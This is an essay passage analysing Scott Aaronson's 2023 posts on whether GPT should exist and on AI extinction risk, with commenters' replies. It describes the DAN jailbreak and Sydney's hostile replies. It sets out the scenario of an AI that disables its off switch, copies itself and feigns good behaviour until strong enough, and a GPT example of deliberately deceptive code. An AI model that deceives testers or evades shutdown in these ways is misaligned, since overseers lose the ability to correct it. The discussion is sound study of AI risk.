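# Scott Aaronson's 2023 posts "Should GPT Exist?" and "Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?"

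## Who wrote the posts, and what they answered

Scott Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who works on quantum computing. He has written the blog *Shtetl-Optimized* since 2005. In February and March 2023 he published three posts on it about whether the world should keep building large language models (LLMs), systems that learn to predict text, such as the GPT models behind ChatGPT. He thought it should, with caution. At the time he was on a year's leave at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and some of his friends and readers believed that OpenAI was endangering everyone alive.

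In *Should GPT exist?*, posted on 22 February, Aaronson argued that LLMs had so far done too little harm, and promised too much knowledge, to justify banning them. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, posted on 6 March, he explained why he gave only about a 2% chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction, and why he doubted that a mind far above ours would care only about something like paperclips. On 30 March, heَ responded to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in scaling up the largest models. In that post, *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he argued that a halt needs a coherent reason, and that people who expected AI to kill everyone had one but signatories who still belittled GPT did not.

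Two days later, in *Quips are what I've got*, Aaronson (2023) wrote that he had no belief system for settling such large questions, and that he mostly just had quips and jokes and tried to do right on smaller matters. He was half joking, but the posts do argue by analogy and anecdote, so anyone analyzing them often has to work out the premise from a joke.

### His work at OpenAI

OpenAI approached Aaronson in the spring of 2022. He had studied AI for a year or two as a graduate student, around 2000, then left it for quantum computing, where he could prove clean theorems. In an interview published in April 2023 on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he told the host, Daniel Filan, that he had wondered why on earth the company wanted him. The recruiters' pitch was that complexity theorists like him know how a weak verifier can check the claims of a much stronger prover, which it has no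 reason to trust, by asking the right questions. If the prover is a powerful AI, the problem looks a good deal like AI safety.

Aaronson described his first five months at OpenAI in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, given on 14 November 2022. His audience was a student club of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. OpenAI was happy for him to talk about safety, but not about what its newest systems could do. In weekly calls, Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, kept asking him for the mathematical definition of goodness. Aaronson promised to keep thinking about it, and meanwhile worked on watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in GPT's text so that someone with a secret key can show that a machine wrote it. Most of the misuses he could think of, from faked term papers to mass propaganda, depend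 on concealing GPT's part in them.

An LLM writes one token at a time (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). At each step, the neural network gives every candidate token a probability p, and the company's server normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's scheme changes only how the server chooses the token. It uses a secret key to compute a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate, based on that candidate and the few tokens before it. These numbers look random to anyone without the key. The server then picks the candidate with the largest r^(1/p).

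To a user without the key, each token still appears with probability exactly p, so the text is no worse than before. This is because choosing the largest r^(1/p) is the same as choosing the smallest ln(1/r)/p, and for a random r that quantity behaves like the waiting time of an alarm that rings at average rate p. The chance that a given alarm rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The rates are the token probabilities, which add up to 1, so that chance is p.

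Someone who holds the key can test a suspect text by adding up ln(1/(1−r)) over its tokens. The average per token is 1 in ordinary writing and higher in watermarked writing, because the rule favours values of r close to 1. In a prototype by the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner, a few hundred tokens gave a reasonable signal. The method gets little signal where the next word is almost certain ("The ball rolls down the ..."), and anyone can remove the watermark by having another AI paraphrase the text. When the first post appeared, OpenAI had not deployed the watermark and was still weighing the pros and cons.

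A second project addressed a more distant danger. Cryptographers had shown how to plant a backdoor in a small neural network, a secret input that makes the network produce whatever the planter chose. Nobody can feasibly find the backdoor, even by reading all the network's parameters. Aaronson proposed using such a backdoor as an off switch that an AI could not remove without rebuilding itself from scratch.

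### The weeks before the first post

By late February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, a hundred million people had signed up for it. Some of them got round its safeguards by telling it that it was in "DAN mode", for "Do Anything Now", an alter ego without rules. It would then explain, for instance, why shoplifting is awesome. Early that month Microsoft had announced a new version of its search engine Bing with a GPT chatbot built in. On 15 February the software developer Simon Willison (2023) wrote about the chatbot's behaviour and used one of its replies as his headline: "I will not harm you unless you harm me first".

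"Sydney" was Microsoft's internal codename for this chatbot. It declared its love to a *New York Times* reporter and explained at length why his wife could not love him as it did. It also attacked a *Washington Post* reporter who planned to publish their conversation. Aaronson found it hard to share the public's anger, asking "how can anyone stop being fascinated for long enough to be angry?"

Many of the people who wrote to Aaronson were angry, and most of those thought that OpenAI had been too open and had set off a race with Google. They argued that OpenAI had put great effort into reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that adjusts a model towards the answers people rate highly, and still could not keep ChatGPT out of an "evil mode". They therefore saw little hope of controlling GPT-6 or GPT-7, which might help somebody build a biological weapon. They considered the safeguards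 of 2023 superficial, and perhaps worse than nothing if they made people complacent. They believed the only measures that mattered were to stop the progress of generative AI or to take it out of public use, and *Should GPT Exist?* is Aaronson's answer to that demand.

### Two camps with one conclusion

Aaronson divides the people who worry about AI into an "ethics" camp and an "alignment" camp. The ethics camp worries that existing systems pick up bias from training data, spread misinformation and enrich companies. The alignment camp worries that a superintelligent AI will kill everyone. Alignment is also the name of the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity want. In the lecture he said that the two camps despise each other, and that politics makes it worse, since the ethics people are nearly all on the left and the alignment people are often centrists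 or libertarians. He admitted that he was radically oversimplifying.

By February, Aaronson thought two groups of critics wanted GPT withdrawn for opposite reasons. The alignment camp thinks GPT works too well and that every improvement brings catastrophe nearer. The other critics call it a glorified autocomplete with no common sense, and want it withdrawn because the public will believe it anyway. Aaronson respected the alignment camp's reasoning but had trouble with the other argument. He heard contempt for ordinary users in it, as if experts knew better than to trust GPT but the plebs would be fooled.

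That reasoning is too quick, because an unreliable medical device is dangerous when people rely on it, and someone can say so without despising patients. Aaronson also named no one from the ethics camp who had asked for a shutdown. Still, events partly supported him five weeks later, when Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of LLMs, signed the pause letter alongside people who feared extinction.

### Orthodox and Reform

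"Orthodox" is Aaronson's label for the position of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than twenty years that AI will kill everyone, and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation around him. Roughly, the argument is that nothing in physics makes the human brain the upper limit of intelligence, so machines may pass it, perhaps very suddenly. High intelligence can go with almost any goal (the Orthogonality Thesis), and nobody knows how to give a machine the goals we would choose for it. Whatever goal an AI has, it will achieve less of it if humans switch it off, so it has a reason to disable the switch, copy itself across the internet, and behave perfectly until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Its good behaviour before then therefore proves nothing. In the standard example, an AI in charge of a paperclip factory converts the solar system into paperclips.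 Yudkowsky thinks humanity gets only one try at preventing such an outcome, and he expects it to fail.

Aaronson had known this argument since about 2006 and never called it impossible. His objection was practical. He asked what people wanted him to do about it, even if it was all true. He said in the lecture that a science needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory, so that something outside the researcher shows when he has gone wrong. Alignment had neither, and a field without either risks working on whatever its leaders say is important. GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E changed his mind about the field, because they were too weak to destroy anything and people could try out safety measures on them and see what happened.

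In *Reform AI Alignment*, a blog post from the same month as the lecture, Aaronson named two camps in AI alignment after branches of Judaism and listed eight differences between the camps.

| | Orthodox | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| What decides the outcome | A few elite engineers, within a decade or two | AI together with war, climate and politics, all entangled |
| The public | Most people cannot understand the issue | Winning broad support is close to a moral duty |
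| Main danger | A deceptive AI with strange goals | Bad people with powerful AI, at least as much |
| Research on present systems | Of limited interest | One of the only sources of feedback |
| Speed | Hours or days from harmless-looking to lethal | A slow train wreck, visible decades ahead |
| A drastic "pivotal act" to stop anyone building a misaligned AI | Much discussed; worldwide surveillance, for example | Could cause the very calamity |
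| Mainstream science | Too slow to help | AI safety needs it on board |
| Intelligence alone | Enough to take over the world | Also needs power, machinery and probably human allies |

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who defended the Orthodox side in the comments, thought the first half of this list was lopsided but basically right and the second half was unfair. He wrote that even Yudkowsky had often talked of a transition of about six months, and that the Orthodox would love mainstream scientists to join them and doubted only that the scientists would act in time. He agreed that an AI would need electricity and human helpers, but thought a clever one would get them by playing dumb, persuading people and hacking.

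His best question was how studying the failures of present systems such as DALL-E would show which methods work on an AI that may be deceiving its testers. In answer, Aaronson told Filan that deceit will develop gradually, like every other ability. Someone had asked GPT for a sorting program that secretly treats the number five differently, in a way no inspector would notice. GPT produced code with a condition named "not five" that actually tests whether the number *is* five. This was lying at a preschooler's level, and Aaronson expected an elementary-school liar next, with a chance to learn from each stage. He agreed with Yudkowsky that if AI instead jumped straight from harmless to secretly plotting, "it sounds like we're doomed".

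The Reform programme depends on AI abilities growing gradually, and Aaronson offered only weak evidence that they would. He pointed to GPT's mathematics, which had improved in stages, with mistakes he recognised from a thousand exams he had graded. But a model gains nothing by hiding its skill at algebra, whereas a test would tend to miss how good a skilled deceiver is.

In *AI safety*, Aaronson said the AXRP interview was probably closer to his current views than anything else he had said or written. In the interview, he remarked that he and Yudkowsky had "literally switched positions", since Yudkowsky had urged everyone to work on the problem for decades but now thought it nearly hopeless, just as Aaronson was finding it interesting. Filan objected that Yudkowsky still wanted people to try. In *Reform AI Alignment* (2023), his slides for a talk in Montenegro that May, Aaronson summarized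 his side as a rule: "Whatever the worry, start where you can make progress!"

His view of the danger had shifted too. In the February post he gave Yudkowsky and his circle "eternal credit" for making people take the doom scenario seriously. He apologised for anything he had said before the rise of deep learning that was, on balance, too dismissive of it, though he added that most of his literal words held up fine. He was blunter in the lecture about the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who used to predict that sheer computing power would produce human-level AI. Aaronson had thought this the stupidest thesis he had ever heard, but he now said Kurzweil had been "way more right than most of us expected".

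### The salary

A commenter on the March post, Lattice (comment 126), speculated that Aaronson had "unwittingly been bought by OpenAI", and that he was cheerful because he had a salary and a fascinating problem to work on, but mistakenly thought an argument had made him so.

Aaronson had already answered a milder version in comment 80. He wrote that if he had seen any evidence that the people paying him were terrible, he would face a severe test of his honesty and courage, "so I guess it's lucky that I haven't!" He added that even many friends who thought OpenAI was endangering all life on earth considered its leaders well-intentioned. In comment 131, when a reader asked how much his views had changed since he joined, he answered "Not much, I don't think". He said LLMs astonished him more than before, but mostly because of developments that were public anyway. In a note for new readers on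 9 March, attached to a post about the linguist Noam Chomsky, he wrote that he had taken the job partly because he already held these views or something close to them. He also said that nobody at OpenAI had asked for that post or seen it beforehand.

None of this can refute the charge that OpenAI's money influenced Aaronson without his knowing it, since he would report the same things if it had. The order of events is stronger evidence. Aaronson had kept his distance from Yudkowsky's movement for some sixteen years before OpenAI paid him anything, and his own apology indicates that he used to be less alarmed about AI. The salary did not create that distance, though it may have helped preserve it as GPT's abilities grew. OpenAI recruited a critic of the doomers after reading his blog, so it had no need to change his mind.

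His friends among the rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, questioned him about the company instead. When he visited the San Francisco Bay Area just before the March post, they asked how he could defend OpenAI's existence when its alliance with Microsoft had provoked Google into a race. He replied that his own job there was safety. They said they were delighted about that, and only wondered why he did not seem more "sad and defeated" as he did it. His reply did not defend OpenAI itself, but he gave Filan a fuller defence, arguing that Google, Facebook or the Chinese government would do whatever OpenAI held back, and that it was better for the public to see what was possible while there was still time to respond. This argument assumes that the rivals would have moved about as fast if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, which nobody could check in 2023.

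## How much risk he would accept, and how much he saw

The argument about rivals would apply equally to a technology that Aaronson disliked, but he liked this one very much. In *Should GPT Exist?*, he wrote that a central part of why he wanted LLMs in the world was "curiosity and wonder". For a million years, he explained, only humans and their closest extinct relatives had been able to hold an intelligent conversation. People had prayed to gods and searched the stars with radio telescopes, but had yet to receive an answer. Now "an alien has awoken", made by humans out of all the words on the internet, and he wanted to learn everything it could teach. Its mistakes in arithmetic made it more interesting to him, and he would have found it just as fascinating if it felt nothing.

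Aaronson's curiosity about GPT doesn't justify releasing it to the public, since a few hundred researchers could study it in a laboratory. His critics objected to its public use, and he defended the release mostly by pointing to the lack of serious harm so far.

He also distrusted certainty, and gave the example of the anti-nuclear activists of the 1970s and 80s. He had never read of one who had "a smidgen of doubt". They believed they were saving the world from meltdowns, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. In his account, they tied reactors up in bureaucracy and drove up their cost, which forced the world to burn more fossil fuel and helped create the climate catastrophe. He added that if global warming turns out to be the only thing preventing an ice age, the activists will have saved civilization after all.

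Some readers disputed Aaronson's history of nuclear power. On Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, one commenter put most of the blame on deregulated electricity markets, where reactors were unprofitable. Another thought that nuclear power looks safe today partly because governments regulated it heavily and the industry grew slowly. A commenter on Aaronson's own post said that most of the activists must have expected oil to run out soon anyway. But even if Aaronson has the history right, it shows only that confident people can be wrong about a frightening technology. Plenty of people were just as confident that carbon dioxide was harmless. A country that makes the wrong choice about reactors can also reverse it later.

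Because of such reversals, Aaronson declined to endorse anyone's detailed scenario for the coming decades, utopian or dystopian, no matter how many hours of argument supported it. Instead, he argued that if AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy the world, then it is like every earlier technology, from stone tools to computers, in important respects. If it does become that powerful, then at some earlier point "it'll be really damned impressive", and humanity will have had a chance to make use of it. He did not claim that such an AI would be good, but he thought we could rule out the annihilation of all life by "something boring".

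The dichotomy gives the order of events but not the time between them, and an impressive AI would be of little use if it arrived only a month before the disaster. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *AI 2*, an issue of his AI newsletter, that the way AI wipes us out might well be fascinating, but the universe afterwards would be very boring, with nobody left to be interested. The logic also has a gap, because a mediocre AI could help end the world by giving bad advice to a president with missiles.

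### The Faust parameter

Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a comparably permanent ruin of humanity's future) that the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as they have answers. He had in mind questions about the true quantum theory of gravity, what came before the Big Bang, the nature of consciousness, and why there is anything at all. He confessed that his own Faust parameter "might be as high as 0.02".

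Tom Bouely, a commenter on the March post, called this figure "absolutely insane" and asked whether Aaronson would bet his children's lives at those odds. Aaronson replied that he had to consider the chance that the answers would let his children live for millions of years, or save them from whatever would otherwise have killed them. This reply adds longer life to the benefit described in the February post, which was knowledge for its own sake. Without longer life, a 2% risk to eight billion people means 160 million deaths on average in exchange for satisfying curiosity. A reader of Astral Codex Ten found it worrying that the number came from someone whose job was to stop OpenAI from destroying the world, and wondered what the Faust parameter of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, might be. Mowshowitz, who feared AI far more than Aaronson did, said he would go "substantially higher" than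 2% himself.

The definition also assumes that the answers are guaranteed, which no AI company can promise. If AI had only a 50% chance of finding them, then by a simple expected-value calculation, someone who would accept a 2% risk for guaranteed answers should accept only about 1%.

### The estimate of 2%

A Faust parameter is how much risk of catastrophe a person would accept, not how likely they think catastrophe is. Someone could accept a 2% risk, believe that the risk was 50%, and campaign to shut OpenAI down. Many readers nevertheless took Aaronson's figure for a forecast. In the second comment on the February post, a reader called his position inconsistent and asked him for an explicit number, saying that nobody could reasonably put the risk below 0.3 but giving no argument for that figure. Mowshowitz complained that Aaronson never argued why the risk was so low, and that the post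 felt like "a general refusal to engage with the important questions".

In the March post, Aaronson pointed out that he had never said 2% was his estimate, but after thinking it over, he settled on 2% as the chance that the generative AI race would "play a central causal role in the extinction of humanity". He thought it about as likely, or perhaps more likely, to play such a role in saving humanity. On balance, he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution". When a commenter asked what that meant, he admitted that Yudkowsky might call the same thing "reckless abandon".

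His estimate for existential catastrophe from all causes was much higher. Even before AI, he had put the chance of one in the coming century well above 2%, because of nuclear war, runaway climate change and ecosystem collapse, and he thought the rise of AI had certainly not lowered it. He expected AI to play some part in any such catastrophe because it would play some part in everything. To show how hard it could be to assign blame, he asked whether AI had already brought down American democracy. He suggested that Donald Trump might never have won in 2016 without Facebook's recommendation algorithm, but that most people would not call the algorithm the main cause. He imagined the survivors of a future cataclysm still arguing about how much AI had to do with it.

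The 2% therefore leaves out a lot of risk, because it counts only cases in which AI's role is "central". Suppose AI makes governments more nervous and raises the chance of a nuclear war by three percentage points, and that historians would blame the governments. None of those three points would count towards Aaronson's figure, though all would be a reason for caution. Deciding whether to proceed requires an estimate of how much AI changes the total risk, and he didn't give one.

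Even if we accept his two figures, they don't determine when to proceed. Suppose the chances of doom and rescue are both exactly 2%, so that they cancel out compared with a world without AI. If a delay would halve the chance of doom without changing the chance of rescue, waiting would be one percentage point better than going ahead at once. A nuclear war might come before the rescue does, but if the need for rescue is spread evenly over a century, a five-year delay loses only a twentieth of the 2 points, or 0.1. That leaves a net gain of 0.9 points. The main dispute is over whether a delay would make AI any safer.

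The commenter dankane asked where the low figure came from. In the March post, Aaronson relied mainly on his doubt that a superintelligence would have inhuman goals, which he supported with human history and his own feelings. In comment 26, dankane wrote that such analogies might make a good outcome plausible but gave no cause for confidence. Aaronson answered in comment 27 that he was far from confident. He said his analogies only lowered the probability that AI destroys the world until he could not compare it with the probability that AI saves it. In comment 46, dankane replied that one example of a species whose intelligence had somewhat improved its goals could perhaps support that claim, but could not get anyone near 98% confidence that AI would not destroy civilization. Dankane is right, because someone who cannot tell which of two probabilities is larger has not shown that either is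 small.

### Betting everything

Scott Alexander replied to Aaronson in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (Astral Codex Ten, March 2023). He granted that technology in general is "a great bet", and that too much caution had done harm in nuclear power and housing. But he argued that a sensible gambler never stakes everything on one bet, however good, and that "pursuing a technology that could destroy the world is betting 100%".

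The Kelly rule tells a gambler who faces a series of favourable bets what share of his money to stake on each. When a win pays as much as a loss costs, the share equals his edge, which is his chance of winning minus his chance of losing. In the example from Putanumonit's *Kelly Bet on Everything* (2020), he has a 55% chance of winning and a 45% chance of losing, so he should stake 10%. If he instead stakes everything ten times in a row, he ends with about 2.6 times his starting money on average. But he has only about one chance in 400 of winning all ten bets and holding 1,024 times his starting money, and otherwise he is broke. If he stakes a tenth of what he has each time, he can lose all ten bets and still have 35% of his starting money.

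Several of Alexander's readers objected that the rule suits only people who value money logarithmically, meaning that each doubling is worth the same to them. The blog Entropic Thoughts quotes Kelly's answer that the logarithm comes from the arithmetic of repeated bets, not from how the gambler values money. The problem with applying the rule to extinction is instead that, read strictly, it forbids a one-in-a-million chance of ruin as firmly as a one-in-three chance. One reader asked whether physicists should then stop looking for new particles, in case they tip the universe into a different state.

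Other readers said that AI research is a long series of small bets, such as the chess program Stockfish, ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion, and that the Kelly criterion recommends raising the stakes as the bets pay off. That argument works as long as each new system risks only a small loss, which is what Alexander doubted. Others said that giving up AI is an all-or-nothing bet too. This has some force for Aaronson, because he thought the future fairly bleak without AI, but a society that stops developing AI can usually start again.

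In *AI 3*, Mowshowitz thought the talk of Kelly bets obscured the real disagreement, and he seems to be right. By his account, Aaronson and Scott Alexander would both refuse to build human-level AI at a 10% risk of ruin, and both would reluctantly go ahead at 1%. They differ because Aaronson put the risk at about 2%, while Alexander and Mowshowitz put it at least ten times higher. Mowshowitz took Aaronson's image of the alien literally, and he would not be 98% sure that a creature that is helpful so far, but will soon be too powerful to control, would behave well.

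Some of this gap may come from the two men answering different questions. Mowshowitz asked how likely it is that everyone dies *if* someone builds human-level AI before 2050. Aaronson's 2% also covers futures in which AI remains a tool, which he considered "entirely plausible". If he had put the chance of an AI able to take over at 20%, for example, his 2% would have meant a 10% risk once such an AI existed. By Mowshowitz's account, Aaronson would have refused that bet.

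### Uncertainty as a reason for calm

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander attacked arguing from "we have literally no idea how it could go" to "it'll be fine". He was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution, not to Aaronson. Cowen had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, that extinction by AI is one distant possibility among many, and that we should go ahead with AI.

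Alexander asked his readers to imagine astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. People would have no idea what was going to happen, but they wouldn't conclude that there was nothing to worry about. Past frequencies don't help either. About a hundred major inventions since the start of farming have failed to kill humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent species has succeeded its ancestor about a dozen times, and the ancestor died out every time, which suggests a risk near 100%. He estimated the risk at 33%.

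Aaronson's February post comes close to this fallacy. He too described an alien on Earth whose plans nobody could predict, and he concluded that "we should hold our fire". But he also gave other reasons, and in March he gave a number, which Cowen had not done. In *On being wrong about AI* (December 2023), he described a similar mistake in his own past. He had told Yudkowsky in 2009 that, for all he knew, human-level AI might take thousands of years. He wrote that he had taken this for radical uncertainty, but had in fact put the whole burden of proof on people who expected dramatic change. He concluded that one must never use ignorance "as an excuse to default" to the guess that things will stay much the same.

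Aaronson also explained the 2% in that post. He joked that he had reached it by "a rigorous Bayesian methodology", taking the geometric mean of the roughly 50% that his rationalist friends would consider sane and the roughly 0.1% that all his other friends would, so that both camps would sneer at him equally. That mean is indeed about 2.2%. He offered no other derivation, so the 2% should not be treated as a measurement.

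He also narrowed what the number meant. In March it covered any extinction in which the AI race was a central cause. In December he said it was for "the classic AGI-doom paperclip-maximizer-like scenario", and that he gave a much higher probability to a catastrophe in which AI played some causal role. He imagined a headline on humanity's last day about whether the president, Kim Jong Un or "AdvisorBot-4" had decided to launch the missiles. An AI adviser of that kind could be boring, so his December view fits badly with the February dichotomy.

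### The theorems arrive

In February 2023 Aaronson imagined a future GPT proving the Riemann Hypothesis and P≠NP as easily as ChatGPT writes poems about a sorting algorithm. The Riemann Hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and P≠NP is the conjecture that computers can't quickly solve some problems whose solutions they can quickly check. "Be honest," he asked his readers, "wouldn't you like to find out?"

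On 24 November 2026, Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic had used AI to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which includes the original Riemann Hypothesis as a special case. The day before, Anthropic and then OpenAI had also released proofs of VP≠VNP, an algebraic analogue of P≠NP that researchers had considered a warm-up for it since the late 1970s.

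VP≠VNP concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from an n×n table of numbers. Each is a sum of products that take one number from every row and every column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign, which makes a shortcut possible. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Any circuit that computes it by adding and multiplying needs at least exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) gates, for some constant c. This bound grows faster than any fixed power of n, though far more slowly than the roughly 2^n gates of the best known method.

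P≠NP itself was still open. Aaronson's confidence in it had fallen from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how hard such problems are. His confidence rose to 96% after the VP≠VNP result. He thought a proof of P≠NP might come the next day or in a year: "Who the hell knows?"

AI has become as impressive as he said it would, and the world is still here. This does little to decide between him and Yudkowsky, because both expected AI to become brilliant before it could kill everyone. The dichotomy was comforting in 2023 because AI had yet to reach the brilliant stage, which it had done by late 2026. Two months before the wine, Aaronson had written that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge facing civilization. In the same week as the VP≠VNP proofs, three computer scientists posted a faster method for finding the network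 of least total weight that connects a set of points, and credited the main ideas to an OpenAI model. Aaronson's wife, Dana, had spent about two years on that problem. He wrote that he would not call his drinking sad, "but just … *thirsty*", and that he prayed to find, "at the bottom of this terrifying rollercoaster", a world that he and his children would be glad to live in.

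## Does greater intelligence bring better goals?

Aaronson's low estimate of the risk depended on his doubt that a superintelligence would have inhuman goals, which he traced to his own feelings. When friends asked why he wasn't more terrified, he took the question as an emotional one and gave what he called his emotional answer. He restated the fear of AI in words a medieval peasant could follow: an alien has arrived that may soon be far cleverer than we are, it might be plotting to kill us, and its kindness so far proves nothing, so we should destroy it first unless we can shackle it. To Aaronson this sounded like school bullies stuffing nerds into lockers or, with higher stakes, like Pol Pot sending people with glasses to work in the fields, or antisemites throughout history.

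Aaronson had been one of those nerds. He fought with bullies and with schools that made him do rote mathematics at everyone else's pace, then dropped out and started college at 15. When he later met people who were smarter than he was, he resolved to befriend and learn from them. Now he felt that the doomers wanted him "to play the bully this time", perhaps by using his physical strength to unplug an AI that had none. He didn't yet know whose side he would take in a war with an alien intelligence. A commenter, Jordan, found a 1998 text in which the young Yudkowsky pledged his first allegiance to the Singularity, the coming of minds beyond ours, and wrote that "if it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them."

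Aaronson conceded that Yudkowsky could easily list 30 flaws in the analogy. He spelled out only one, which is that a superintelligence would surpass the mathematician Évariste Galois by far more than Galois surpassed the average bully. This gap matters because bullies pick on weaker people, and the fear about superintelligence is that humans would be the weaker party.

The commenter dankane raised a different objection to the analogy, that choosing not to have children because you are unsure how they will turn out is very different from bullying a nerd who already exists. Aaronson accepted this, but said that preventing nerds from existing also seemed bad, and that the Nazis would still have been evil if they had "merely" sterilized Jews. Dankane answered that sterilization takes away other people's freedom to have children, and that the right comparison was a couple who decide to have none.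 Aaronson later told another reader that every person and company should have the right to refrain from creating a superintelligence. This greatly weakens the analogy, because no superintelligence existed in 2023 to be bullied, and his critics were asking companies not to make one.

In comment 67, Anthony Sinclair complained that nerds still feel like victims long after some of them have gained billions of dollars and the power to change billions of lives. Aaronson asked whether Sinclair would tell people with other childhood traumas to just get over it. Aaronson's reply reasonably objects to Sinclair's tone but doesn't answer his point about power.

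### The thesis and its versions

An argument about the Orthogonality Thesis lay behind the feelings. LessWrong's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a page first published on the reference site Arbital, defines it as the claim that "there can exist arbitrarily intelligent agents pursuing any kind of goal". If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and we would still remember to eat. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same reasoning without the money.

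The weak form of the thesis is only that such a mind is possible. The strong form is that the mind also need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything, because wanting paperclips is no harder than working out how to make them. Both forms exclude goals that nobody could achieve even if paid to, such as making the number of apples on a table odd and even at once.

Neither form of the thesis predicts what kind of AI people will build. The LessWrong page states that the thesis does not cover every way of constructing an AI. The weak form is hard to dispute. The economist Caplan (2016), answering a list of Yudkowsky's premises, found most of the one about this thesis too full of jargon to judge, but readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

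Aaronson also accepted the existence claim. He wrote that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some people with an IQ of 180 care mostly about heroin. He rejected what he called the practical version, that we can infer nothing about the goals of the minds we are likely to build from how intelligent they are. At most, he believed in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". The name treats intelligence and good goals as two lines. Orthogonal lines meet at a right angle, so moving along one makes no progress along the other. If the angle is slightly smaller, a mind that becomes more intelligent also moves some way towards better goals.

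If we take the geometry literally, the correlation between intelligence and goodness is the cosine of the angle between them. Aaronson never named an angle, but at 80 degrees the correlation would be about 0.17, and intelligence would account for about 3% of the variation in how good minds are. A correlation that weak would be little comfort to anyone who had to trust one particular machine.

Greater intelligence could also bring worse goals. According to the LessWrong page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives some probability to the idea that only certain goals stay stable in a powerful AI that reflects on itself, and that human-friendly goals may not be among them. Darian, a commenter on Aaronson's post, doubted the orthogonality thesis because intelligent animals can depart from the goals that natural selection gave them. Humans, for example, evolved to have descendants but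 can choose celibacy. This is evidence that intelligence affects goals, but it should worry anyone who trains an AI, because the AI could likewise depart from the goals it was trained to have.

### Education and the human brain

Aaronson's main evidence that greater intelligence tends to bring better goals was education. He argued that education had made people better at getting what they wanted, but had also improved their goals by widening their empathy, and had led to the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He allowed for exceptions such as A. Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, and thought the world would be better if Khan had never learned how to build nuclear weapons. Still, he argued that anyone who believes that knowledge makes people morally better can't also accept the practical version of the orthogonality thesis.

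Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily bring better goals. Joshua Zelinsky pointed out in comment 13 that learning may bring the typical human brain closer to values we agree are good because of how that brain is set up, which wouldn't make it true of minds in general. A reader's comment under the LessWrong post *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True* explains how this could work. A child who learns that stealing makes the victim suffer may stop stealing, because the child already cares about other people's suffering, but a psychopath who learns the same fact will carry on. Similarly, a stupid paperclip maximizer taught by a clever one will make more paperclips, because its goal hasn't changed.

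In comment 176 on Aaronson's post, Jisk estimated that all humans, including psychopaths, share 80% of human values, and that everyone except psychopaths shares about 95%. Hitler and Bertrand Russell would then differ only within the last 5%. Jisk estimated that an AI would share about 20%, mostly useful things like a desire for security, and that training might at best add another 20%. All these figures are guesses, and the ones for AI look low for a system that learned nearly everything it knows from human writing. But Jisk is right that comparing educated and uneducated people is very weak evidence about a mind that lacks what both groups have.

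Aaronson narrowed his claim in a reply to another critic, Tom Bouely. He said he had noticed no correlation at all between intelligence and kindliness, only one between intelligence (or education) and "making morally justified decisions even in novel or unfamiliar situations". People worried about superintelligence would probably care more about kindliness.

### The Second World War as a test

Aaronson called the Second World War a "civilization-scale test of the Orthogonality Thesis". In his telling, the professors who became Nazis were mostly second-raters who resented better colleagues; Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan were among the few exceptions. The Allies had Szilard, von Neumann, Fermi, Turing and dozens of others, who built the weapons and broke the codes. He argued that the more moral side won, partly because its morality attracted the more thoughtful people, and called this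 perhaps his best reason for optimism about anything.

Aaronson's readers gave counterexamples. Bouely listed Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, founders of modern statistics who promoted eugenics, and Fritz Haber, the chemist who turned chlorine into a weapon for the German army in the First World War. He also mentioned the Nazi rocket engineers, who knew that slaves from concentration camps were building their rockets. Aaronson answered that "the good guys had better scientists who built better weapons". Another reader pointed out that von Neumann, who is on Aaronson's own list, later argued for a preemptive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

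Noah's objection in comment 19 is more damaging than examples of individual villains, which can't refute a correlation. Noah noted that the Red Army did by far the largest share of the fighting against Germany, and that the Soviet Union gained the most from victory, under a ruler who purged intellectuals almost continually. The commenter TGGP thought the smaller side had simply lost, as it usually does, and that much the same had happened in the First World War, when there were no Nazis.

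The flight of talent to the Allies is the part of the story that holds up, but even that is weak evidence that intelligence improves people's goals. Many of the scientists on Aaronson's list were Jews whom the Nazis would have murdered. They could not have worked for Hitler whatever they thought of the two sides, and as the commenter Quill noted, wanting to stay alive doesn't make anyone more moral. The war may show that persecution drives away useful people, but an AI company can't rely on that effect, because an AI can't choose a side before it exists.

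The commenter Lattice argued that it would be bad news if clever people did tend to be better people. That correlation would have given the world some protection, because talent would usually have come with decency. AI would remove that protection by giving intellect to people who lack decency. Lattice wrote that "we would have a billion racist Shakespeares" long before anyone built a superintelligence, and hoped that the Orthogonality Thesis was true after all.

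### Several goals, or none in particular

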